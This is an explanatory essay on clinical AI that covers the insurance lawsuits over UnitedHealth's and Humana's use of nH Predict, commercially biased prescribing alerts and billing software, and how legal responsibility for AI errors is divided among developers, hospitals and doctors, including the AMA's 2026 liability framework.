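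InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The goal would leave almost no room for judgment if it applied to each patient, but much more if it applied to an employee's average.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. It says that only physicians, of whom naviHealth has about 122, can issue a denial, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. The company describes the tool as a way to plan for a patient's discharge and says it gives information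 to facilities and families as well as staff. That is hard to reconcile with the alleged ban on sharing reports.

Even on this account, the prediction could affect when coverage ends. Coordinators also use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, though the company says they ultimately set the schedule using their clinical judgment. Suppose two patients have identical needs, but the tool predicts 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If their coordinators follow the predictions, the first patient faces a possible denial a week earlier. The physician who decides that case may apply the criteria correctly without ever seeing the prediction, but the software would still have influenced when the case reached the physician.

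The 90% error rate in the lawsuit's most quoted claim about nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Out of 10,000 denials, that means 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure may overstate the tool's error rate. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found that 97% of appealed denials processed by naviHealth were reversed, compared with about 95% of appealed nursing-facility denials in general. Such rates suggest that insurers wrongly refuse a lot of care, but the two figures are too close to show that naviHealth's tool is the cause.

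The patient's own doctor is not a neutral standard either, because nursing facilities often earn more when patients stay longer, and a doctor who recommends more days does not pay for them. An insurer can therefore have a legitimate reason to question a stay, even if it uses a bad method to do so.

### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law overrode most of the claims against UnitedHealth. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that two survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. The court will therefore examine whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, not whether the tool is accurate or whether Lokken needed more care. In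 *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid for their insurance because of how UnitedHealth used nH Predict.

A magistrate judge ordered broad disclosure on 9 March 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. UnitedHealth must produce documents about the tool, staff pay and evaluation records, and papers on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, as Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The pay records matter most for assessing influence because they could show whether employees lost money or standing when they disagreed with a prediction. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. UnitedHealth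 Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, again denies the allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, which would let the families sue on behalf of all affected members.

Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky over the same tool. The *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses it of using AI "in place of real doctors" to deny care to elderly patients. Healthcare Dive reports that the plaintiffs allege Humana knew the predictions were often highly inaccurate. In the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), Humana rejects the allegations and says that physicians make its denials.

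More of the case against Humana has survived. In August 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings allowed claims of fraud and unjust enrichment to proceed alongside the contract claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives the patients until 13 April 2027 to file their final brief on certifying a class, so a ruling on the class is unlikely before then. Neither court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment.

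### Billing and speed

American insurers usually pay more for a visit when the notes show that it was complex. Software that drafts notes can suggest a higher billing code or flag a diagnosis that the doctor left out. In an invented example, a tool costs $3,000 a year for each doctor and moves 5% of the doctor's 3,000 annual visits to a code that pays $40 more. That would bring in $6,000 (150 × $40), twice the tool's price, without any change in treatment. Some of that money could be fair payment for work that doctors used to leave out of their notes.

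A diagnosis that a doctor accepts for billing purposes can also affect the patient's care, because it stays in the record, where a colleague may take it as established and a risk model may use it as an input. The doctor sees the suggested code but usually can't tell whether the vendor designed the suggestions for accuracy or for revenue. An auditor could check by having independent coders review the same visits. If the tool corrects codes that are too low but seldom those that are too high, the vendor more likely designed it for revenue.

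Tools that vendors sell on speed raise a different problem. If a hospital buys a note-writing tool to fit in more patients, the extra appointments take up the time doctors would need to check the notes. Doctors could then defer to the tool more, even if the developer did everything well.

### Is there a neutral setting?

Bob Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that removing every commercial interest and telling the software to do what is best for the patient would not be neutral either. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) summarises his essay. Wachter warns that software that pursues every possible benefit for each individual will put the health system on a path to bankruptcy, but that if cost-effectiveness is the default, the public will soon be talking about "AI death panels".

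The threshold formula supports him. Suppose a $200 test finds one treatable disease in every 500 patients, so each case found costs $100,000. Software that always or never recommends the test implies a judgment about whether finding a case is worth that price. Setting c to zero is also a decision about cost, because the money could have paid for someone else's care. Such a decision was in effect built into the language models that proposed costlier care than physicians did.

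Wachter proposes that tools give clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. Doctors seem to want this in some cases. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers about AI systems that prescribe on their own and pass difficult cases to a clinician. When the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, respondents preferred a summary of the competing options. When the system was uncertain because it had seen too few similar patients, they tended to prefer no recommendation at all. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show that a list of options leads to better decisions. Its respondents were also recruited from email lists and may not be typical.

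A list of options can also favor a company's product. Practice Fusion's menu gave clinicians several options, and the manufacturer got what it wanted by having its type of drug appear among them on equal terms. Wachter's version would be harder to abuse because it includes the trade-offs. An honest entry for extended-release opioids would have included the risk of addiction and the CDC's advice to start with something else. But someone would still have to choose which options and harms to show. Doctors also don't have time to weigh trade-offs for every routine order, so most decisions will keep a default. The proposal looks most useful for close and expensive choices, where patients might reasonably disagree.

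### Software and older conflicts of interest

Commercial influence on doctors is much older than software. Drug companies send sales representatives and pay for meals, and doctors who accept these visits and meals tend to prescribe more of the company's drugs, though some may have favoured those drugs already. Fee-for-service payment rewards doctors for each additional test or procedure. A biased tool may therefore replace a biased human decision, and it could be an improvement if its bias is smaller or runs in the opposite direction.

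One alert that shifts prescribing by 1% everywhere harms patients as much as 1,000 sales representatives who each shift it by 1%, but the alert costs less. The opioid manufacturer paid about $10 for each of the 97,000 clinicians its alert reached in the first five months, which is less than the cost of taking them to lunch. At such low prices, a company can profit from very small effects on a great many decisions. The alert also appeared while the doctor was deciding about a particular patient, and doctors can discount what a sales representative tells them much more easily than a prompt with no visible sponsor.

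Software has the advantage of leaving records and being easy to correct. Nobody can reconstruct how a lunch affected a prescription, but Practice Fusion could count its alerts and compare them with the prescriptions that followed. Its emails recorded the motive. The settlement required the company to publish documents about the scheme, and they are now in a public repository announced by the US Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont. Removing the alert stopped it for every clinician at once, whereas a prescribing habit can outlast the sales campaign that created it.

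Those advantages did little for patients while the alert was running. Practice Fusion had figures on the shift in prescribing within five months and presented them to its sponsor as a success. In the UnitedHealth case, the court ordered broad disclosure more than two years after the lawsuit was filed. Software is easier to audit than a doctor's motives, but the companies that profit from it usually hold the records. While they do, paid influence through software is probably worse than the older kind, because it is cheaper and harder for doctors to recognise. If independent auditors could see the payments, the versions of each alert and the prescriptions that followed, influence through software could well become the less harmful kind. Auditors could also ask for an alert to be switched off for a random half of clinicians and compare the two groups' prescriptions, an experiment that is impossible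 with sales lunches.

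## Who is held responsible today when the advice is wrong?

When an American clinician acts on an AI system's wrong advice and the patient is harmed, the patient can seek compensation from the clinician, the hospital that supplied the system, or the company that built it. One lawsuit can name all three, but the patient has to prove something different against each.

### Suing the clinician, the hospital or the developer

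A malpractice claim against a clinician depends on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. The patient usually needs another doctor to testify about that standard. A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system is not automatically negligent, because competent doctors also act on laboratory results that turn out to be wrong. But nobody has settled how thoroughly a competent doctor should check a sepsis score or an AI summary, so the experts on each side can easily disagree.

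The patient must also show that the mistake probably caused the injury, which can be harder than proving the mistake itself. Suppose prompt treatment for sepsis saves 80% of patients and late treatment saves 70%. Out of 100 patients treated late, 30 die, and 10 of those would have lived with prompt treatment. Each of the 30 families can show only a one-in-three chance that the delay caused the death. Under the traditional rule, which requires more than 50%, they would all lose, though some states compensate families for the lost chance of survival.

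A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability), but many doctors who work in American hospitals are not employees. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an unsuitable system or failing to train its staff. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes an imaginary hospital whose software alerts a nurse when it predicts a sepsis risk of 25% or more. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% then developed sepsis, the nurse would have had no alert to ignore. The patient's better claim might be against the hospital for accepting that threshold, though the patient's lawyer would first have to find out that the threshold existed.

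A patient can bring a product liability claim against the developer, arguing that the product had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings. For a design claim, many states require evidence that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury. Obermeyer and colleagues produced this kind of evidence by retraining the cost-prediction program on a different target, but they needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients.

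American courts also disagree about whether software on its own counts as a product. Under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, federal law blocks most state claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Few AI devices have gone through that review, so the ruling gives most of their developers much less protection.

### When the clinician could have said no

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs, a company that adequately warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient. A developer that told doctors how often its sepsis model misses cases could argue that allowing for those misses was the doctor's job. The doctrine is a defence only against claims about warnings, so the patient could still argue that the design was defective.

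The doctrine fits opaque systems poorly. A drug manufacturer can list on the label which patients should not take the drug, but a developer that does not know which patients its network misclassifies can give doctors only a general warning. If that warning goes to the hospital's purchasing committee, the doctor may never see it.

A developer can also argue that the doctor's decision was a superseding cause, a later event that a court treats as breaking the link between the original mistake and the injury. On this argument, the doctor could have overridden the output and unreasonably failed to, so the developer should not pay. The defence normally fails if the later event was foreseeable. Research on automation bias is therefore useful to patients, because a developer that knows how often doctors accept wrong recommendations can hardly call it unforeseeable when one does. (California's legislature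 passed a limit on this defence, but the governor vetoed it.)

### The Alabama heart-screening case

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited a heart defect. His father had died of one in December 2014. The clinic offered a package of up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. The Alabama Supreme Court's opinion of May 2023, published on Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, describes what happened next.

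Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise employees typed them into the company's proprietary software. The software produced a report that marked each result as normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed it. Sampson's report marked the ultrasound of his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as normal. One of the two doctors who owned the clinic read the report, but he later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images while Sampson was alive. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later from an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

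His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise. Under the licence, HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the doctors had to interpret it and make the diagnosis. Alicia Sampson had accused HeartWise of misreading the scan and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, but those were the doctors' tasks.

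The court had reasons beyond the licence, which is the only explanation given in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). It accepted that HeartWise was responsible for the accuracy of its software's rules, but Alicia Sampson had not alleged that those rules were wrong, and none of her experts said so. Her cardiologist testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. A family with evidence of a faulty rule might have had more success under the same licence.

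HeartWise still faced a fraud claim, which the court revived because it found enough evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what the company told the public. The company's brochure promised that the tests would eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and Sampson's mother testified that the family had read its website before he went. A developer can use a licence to divide tasks with a clinic, but it remains responsible for what it tells patients. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, who had never asked the trial court to dismiss those claims. When the case went back to the trial court, no court had yet found anyone liable.

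The decision binds only Alabama's courts, and the software applied a heart specialist's fixed rules instead of using a neural network. Even so, lawyers cite the decision as guidance on AI. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, an analysis from a law firm, uses it to show that contracts can help defend a claim. The analysis also suggests that marketing and training materials should call an AI tool an adjunct to independent medical judgment. A developer can follow that advice without giving clinicians more time or information to exercise that judgment.

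### What vendor contracts add

Hospital software contracts are usually confidential, so there are no good figures on how common particular terms are. But sellers of business software commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate or fit for a particular purpose, and cap their liability to the customer, often at a year's fees. Some also require the customer to indemnify them, which means covering their costs if someone else sues.

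Suppose a hospital pays $300,000 a year for a system, and an injured patient wins $4 million from the hospital. If the developer was half to blame, the hospital might hope to recover $2 million from it. But if their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the hospital can recover only $300,000, or 7.5% of the award. The patient did not sign the contract, so they can sue the developer directly without being bound by the cap. However, an indemnity clause could then require the hospital to pay that award as well.

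Contracts can also limit what clinicians recover from developers. In England, a clinician whom a court holds liable can ask others who share the blame to contribute towards the damages. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers may have excluded this right in their contracts.

### Few decided cases

*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes the signals from American case law as "somewhat faint". Stanford Medicine reports that Mello and Guha analysed more than 800 injury cases involving software of all kinds, inside and outside health care, because AI had seldom appeared in court decisions. Nearly three years later, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) still finds few established precedents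 on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology.

Some pending cases could change this. Two patients who say they had strokes after sinus surgery have sued Acclarent, whose TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the head. Tangermann reports in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* that the FDA has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other problems since the company added AI to the system, including reports of at least ten injuries. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner says no credible evidence connects the AI to the injuries.

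In September 2026, a Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of its documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The court did not rule on fault. If the case reaches a jury, Acclarent may struggle to blame the surgeon for relying on the display, since surgeons use such systems partly because they cannot see exactly where the instrument is.

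In another case, with no clinician to blame, a Florida man has sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that he says nearly killed him. He accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases settle privately, and the rest can take years, so researchers have turned to hypothetical cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. One case had 652 participants and the other had 682, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Each participant read one of five versions of the case and was asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

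One version had no AI. In two others the AI also missed the abnormality, and in the last two the AI flagged it. One version in each pair gave jurors the AI's error rate.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when there was no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the AI had flagged the cancer, also more than when the AI had missed it. Each group had about 130 people, so the six-point drop to 50% could easily be chance, but the rise of nearly 17 points to 72.9% is unlikely to be.

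The researchers call the rise an "AI penalty". It may be partly fair, because a radiologist has more reason to look carefully at a scan when the software has warned about it, and jurors can sensibly expect more care in that case. The penalty is unfair to the extent that jurors assume the AI is nearly always right.

In the study, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI is right on 90% of scans with a bleed and 90% of those without. It flags 45 scans correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two in three flags are false. The jury hears about only one flag, which happened to be right.

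Knowing the error rate also helped radiologists when both they and the AI had missed the bleed. The share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third when they learned the false omission rate, which is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks that knowing AI makes mistakes leads people to sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it, but in this version the radiologist had agreed with it. Perhaps participants reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see. In the example above, only five of the AI's 860 negative results are wrong, so a bleed that it misses is probably unusual.

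The same team then tested whether radiologists could lower their malpractice risk by changing how they work with AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first figure as almost 50% higher than the second, but it is 41% higher.

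The jurors may have given the radiologist credit for taking a second look, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result on the screen, would have separated these two explanations. In both versions of the case, the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage, so the second reading helped only the radiologist. In practice, a second reading would presumably catch some bleeds, but Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that it would also take longer.

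These experiments are better evidence of how AI changes jurors' opinions than of who would win a real trial. Participants did not discuss the case, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* notes that a single yes-or-no answer decided whether the radiologist was liable. Real juries hear experts from both sides and must also decide what caused the injury. Doctors win most malpractice cases decided by American juries, which suggests that a 56% liability rate is already too high for real trials.

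### Following and overriding both carry risk

Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, says clinicians may face a negligence claim if they reject good AI advice, and may become the obvious target for one if they follow bad advice (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*).

The radiology studies and an earlier experiment suggest that overriding AI is legally riskier for a doctor than following it. The experiment asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow AI towards an unusual treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a disagreement will count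 against them if they are wrong.

The threshold rule, H/(H + B), shows how this could affect the choice to order a follow-up scan. If the doctor also expects to lose D, on average, from each missed case, the threshold falls to

H/(H + B + D)

With B = 9H and D = 10H, the risk at which the doctor orders a scan falls from 10% to 5%. If an AI flag made losing a lawsuit 30% more likely, roughly the increase from 56% to 72.9%, D would rise to 13H and the threshold would fall to 4.3%. In this example, the ordinary fear of a lawsuit lowers the threshold much more than the AI penalty does.

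But D also depends on how likely a patient is to sue, which the mock-jury studies did not measure. An ignored warning in the hospital's records might persuade a lawyer to take the case. If it made a lawsuit three times as likely, D would be 39H and the threshold about 2%. Doctors would then scan patients even when 98% of them had nothing wrong, and many would face the worry and cost of a scan. The doctors would be deferring to the AI without believing it. This cannot happen in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a principal who knows the facts always chooses the project she prefers.

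Avoiding AI may not be safe either. Stanford HAI (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out that older decision support software helped hospitals prevent injuries and malpractice claims, and that people could eventually see refusing to adopt new tools as harmful. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello worries that lawyers' warnings about AI will discourage hospitals from using systems that could help patients. Courts have decided very few cases, so those warnings are mostly guesses.

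### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing the legal consequences of an AI's recommendation even though they have little control over how the system produces it. The term compares them to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

Under English law, patients and their lawyers are likely to sue the doctor even if the developer was more to blame, because the doctor is easier to sue. In a product claim, the patient has to identify the defect and prove that it existed, which requires expensive experts when the system is opaque. The main English statute on defective products also probably does not cover software on its own. A claim against the doctor needs much less evidence, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay.

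The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier described a similar pattern in other industries that she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In one case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to fly with unreliable speed readings. Public attention fell largely on the pilots' mistakes. Elish's concept is broader than the liability sink because it covers blame in general, not just who pays.

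A hospital can put doctors in this position through ordinary management. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that makes its doctors responsible for reviewing a fast system's output, then gives them too many patients to do it properly. The doctors formally supervise every decision, and if one goes wrong, they may be blamed for a workflow the clinic designed.

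The word "sink" is somewhat misleading about money, because clinicians seldom pay personally. English hospitals pay for their staff's negligence, and most American doctors have insurance. But the hospital pays as employer only if the clinician was at fault. In the United States, a malpractice payment on a doctor's behalf goes into a national database that hospitals check before they hire. Lawton and colleagues also point out that clinicians can suffer depression and anxiety after harming a patient.

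The argument is still largely a prediction, since courts have hardly ever held a clinician liable for an AI's mistake. The mock-jury studies give it only partial support. The AI penalty applied to radiologists who were wrong when the AI was right, whereas a liability sink is held liable for the AI's errors. The closest test is the version in which both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. Half of the participants found the radiologist liable, much the same as when there was no AI, so relying on software that was also wrong did little or nothing to reduce the radiologist's liability. But nobody asked the participants whether the developer or the hospital should pay.

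Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who wrote in 2025 that physicians were consistently viewed as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers suggest this is because people believe the human operator controls how the technology is used.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers worry instead that for some harms there may be nobody it is fair to blame. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Giubilini (2025) sets out the reasoning in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they could have known about it and had some control over it. Matthias argues that when a machine changes its own rules while operating, neither its users nor its makers meet these conditions. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because it has no values to criticise and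 cannot suffer punishment.

Matthias's medical example is not convincing. He describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer that its makers designed to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this meant more false alarms. Healthy patients therefore receive unnecessary treatment, and he concludes that nobody is responsible. But somebody chose to accept more false alarms, just as somebody chooses every alert threshold, and that person can explain and defend the choice. Many clinical systems also do not change their own rules once they are in use, so for these systems his argument has to rely on their opacity.

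The philosopher Daniel Tigard replied to Matthias in 2021 that there is no such gap. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technology, as they have adapted it to other things. Giubilini argues that whether a gap exists depends on what kind of responsibility people mean. He follows the philosopher David Shoemaker in separating blame for an action from the duty to explain it.

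In an example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He does not deserve blame, but he still owes the family an apology and an account of what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that no one could have expected to be there owes much less. Maximilian Kiener, whom Giubilini discusses, argues that the driver owes more because he had a duty to guard against hitting people, while nobody has a similar duty to guard against hidden vases.

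Doctors resemble the driver because they have a professional duty to protect their patients. A doctor who reasonably relied on a well-tested system that turned out to be wrong may deserve no blame but would still have to explain the decision. Große (2026), in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, a medical student's reply to Giubilini, argues that the doctor can justify the decision by citing the tool's proven reliability, without understanding how the tool works. This is plausible, but most clinical AI has not yet been shown to be reliable. Große places the remaining gap in responsibility with institutions, such as medical schools that might stop teaching students to listen to the heart because software can do it.

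On this view, a complete gap is rare. For most of these harms, somebody chose the target, set the threshold or decided how many patients each doctor would see, and the difficulty is proving it in court. The best candidates for a real gap are results that nobody chose or could reasonably have tested for, such as an unexpected bias toward certain brands in a language model before anyone had noticed it. Even then, a court or legislature could make the developer pay without deciding that anyone there had done wrong, just as the law already makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes.

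## How should responsibility be divided?

Most proposals hold that responsibility should follow authority, control, knowledge of the risk and the ability to prevent harm. The AMA uses these four criteria in its October 2026 guidance on AI agents, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, gave Law360 a shorter version, that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm.

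Few countries have written anything like this into law. In a 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for AI errors. Researchers have also paid less attention to responsibility than to transparency. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 studies and found that responsibility and accountability was the main theme of about one in six, roughly half as many as transparency. These shares are rough because the review selected studies by counting keywords in titles and abstracts and may under-represent legal scholarship.

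### One patient, three faults

In an invented case, a hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The developer advises an alert threshold of 10%, but the hospital has raised it to 20% to reduce alerts. The model also has a defect that halves the estimated risk for patients on dialysis. A dialysis patient whose risk is really 30% therefore gets a score of 15%, and no alert appears. Her doctor finds her feverish and confused, with very low blood pressure, but takes the missing alert as a sign that she doesn't have sepsis, and she dies.

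Correcting any one of the faults would probably have saved her. A sound model would have given a score of 30%, which would have triggered an alert even at the hospital's threshold. The faulty score of 15% would have triggered one at the developer's threshold. The doctor could have treated her without any alert. Each party can therefore truthfully say that she would probably have lived if one of the others had done better, so causation alone can't determine how to divide the responsibility.

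| Fault | Who controlled it | What they could have known | When responsibility shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model halves the risk for dialysis patients | Developer | Tests on dialysis patients would have revealed it | To the hospital, if the developer disclosed the defect and the hospital used the model on these patients anyway |
| The threshold is 20% instead of 10% | Hospital | Its own records show how many cases the higher threshold misses | To the developer, if it recommended the change or withheld the data needed to judge it |
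| The doctor dismisses obvious signs of sepsis | Doctor | The signs were visible at the bedside | To the hospital, if it left the doctor no time to examine patients |

A rule that assigns responsibility according to what each party knew rewards ignorance, because a developer that never tests its model on dialysis patients never learns that it works poorly for them. The rule also has to cover what a party should have found out.

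Assigning responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm can also single out the wrong person. The doctor is nearly always the last one who could have stepped in, so this criterion alone would make the doctor a liability sink. Legal economists avoid this by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose the developer could prevent the dialysis defect for $4 million a year by testing and correcting every version. If doctors instead spent five minutes rechecking each dialysis patient's score, at $2 a minute and a million scores a year, that would cost $10 million and probably catch fewer errors. But the doctor can catch obvious signs at the bedside more cheaply, because the doctor is already there and the developer can't see the patient.

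A fair division of responsibility can also fail in practice if one party can't pay its share. If a jury awards the family $1 million and assigns half of the blame to the developer, the developer's bankruptcy could cost the family $500,000. Some legal systems apply joint and several liability, which lets the family collect the whole sum from any defendant. The hospital might then pay the full $1 million and be unable to recover the developer's half.

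### What the AMA proposes

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the association's guidance to organisations that use these systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnity clauses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the argument that nobody should expect physicians to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

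The Pillay Framework, a similar proposal described in Becker's Hospital Review, holds developers accountable for design, data, performance claims, known limitations and disclosure of updates. It holds health systems accountable for careful buying, local validation, training and fitting the tool into clinical work. Clinicians are accountable for using the tool appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and recording when they rely on it or override it.

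This fits the invented case well, but clinicians may find their duties hard to carry out. If doctors check AI outputs in proportion to the risk, they must check most carefully when patients are sickest and time is shortest. If a doctor sees 40 AI outputs in a shift and spends a minute documenting each decision, the records alone take 40 minutes.

The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November. It decided to seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Under the policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable for a defective product.

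Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians when a product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors that result when clinicians are required to use a particular product.

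The insurance requirement would help the family in the invented case if the developer went bankrupt. The rule on required products also follows from the principle, because a hospital that removes the choice has taken over the doctor's authority. But a hospital can leave a doctor little choice even without a formal requirement, for example by scheduling a patient every ten minutes when the doctor can only keep up by using the software.

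The protections for physicians are harder to defend, at least if lawmakers apply them broadly. Suppose an AI system correctly flags a brain bleed and the radiologist dismisses the flag without looking at the scan again. The product worked, so the patient has no claim against the developer. If the law also protects the radiologist from liability for declining the advice, the patient may have no claim against anyone, even though the radiologist had control and could easily have prevented the harm.

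Under a narrower law, declining AI advice would not in itself be evidence of negligence, but doctors would still have to meet the ordinary standard of care. This would reduce the "AI penalty" that mock jurors imposed on radiologists.

The phrase "as intended" also needs careful definition, because the developer writes the instructions. If the instructions describe the product as an aid to independent judgment, the developer could argue that any doctor who relied on it heavily was misusing it. That would be fair to a doctor who ignored obvious signs of sepsis, but not to one whose dialysis patient looked well and who had no way to detect the defect.

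### Whose interests each proposal serves

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents physicians, and one of its stated aims is to reduce their liability. In a document on the White House's AI action plan, it supports efforts to apportion liability appropriately and to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. In an earlier brief, the AMA made physicians' liability for using or not using AI one of its three priorities for state law.

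This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the same principle would give doctors more responsibility in some cases. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI. A doctor who helps choose an alert threshold gains some control over it and should share responsibility if the choice was careless.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, has put much more responsibility on physicians. Ehrenfeld, a critic of its principles, told Law360 that they would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

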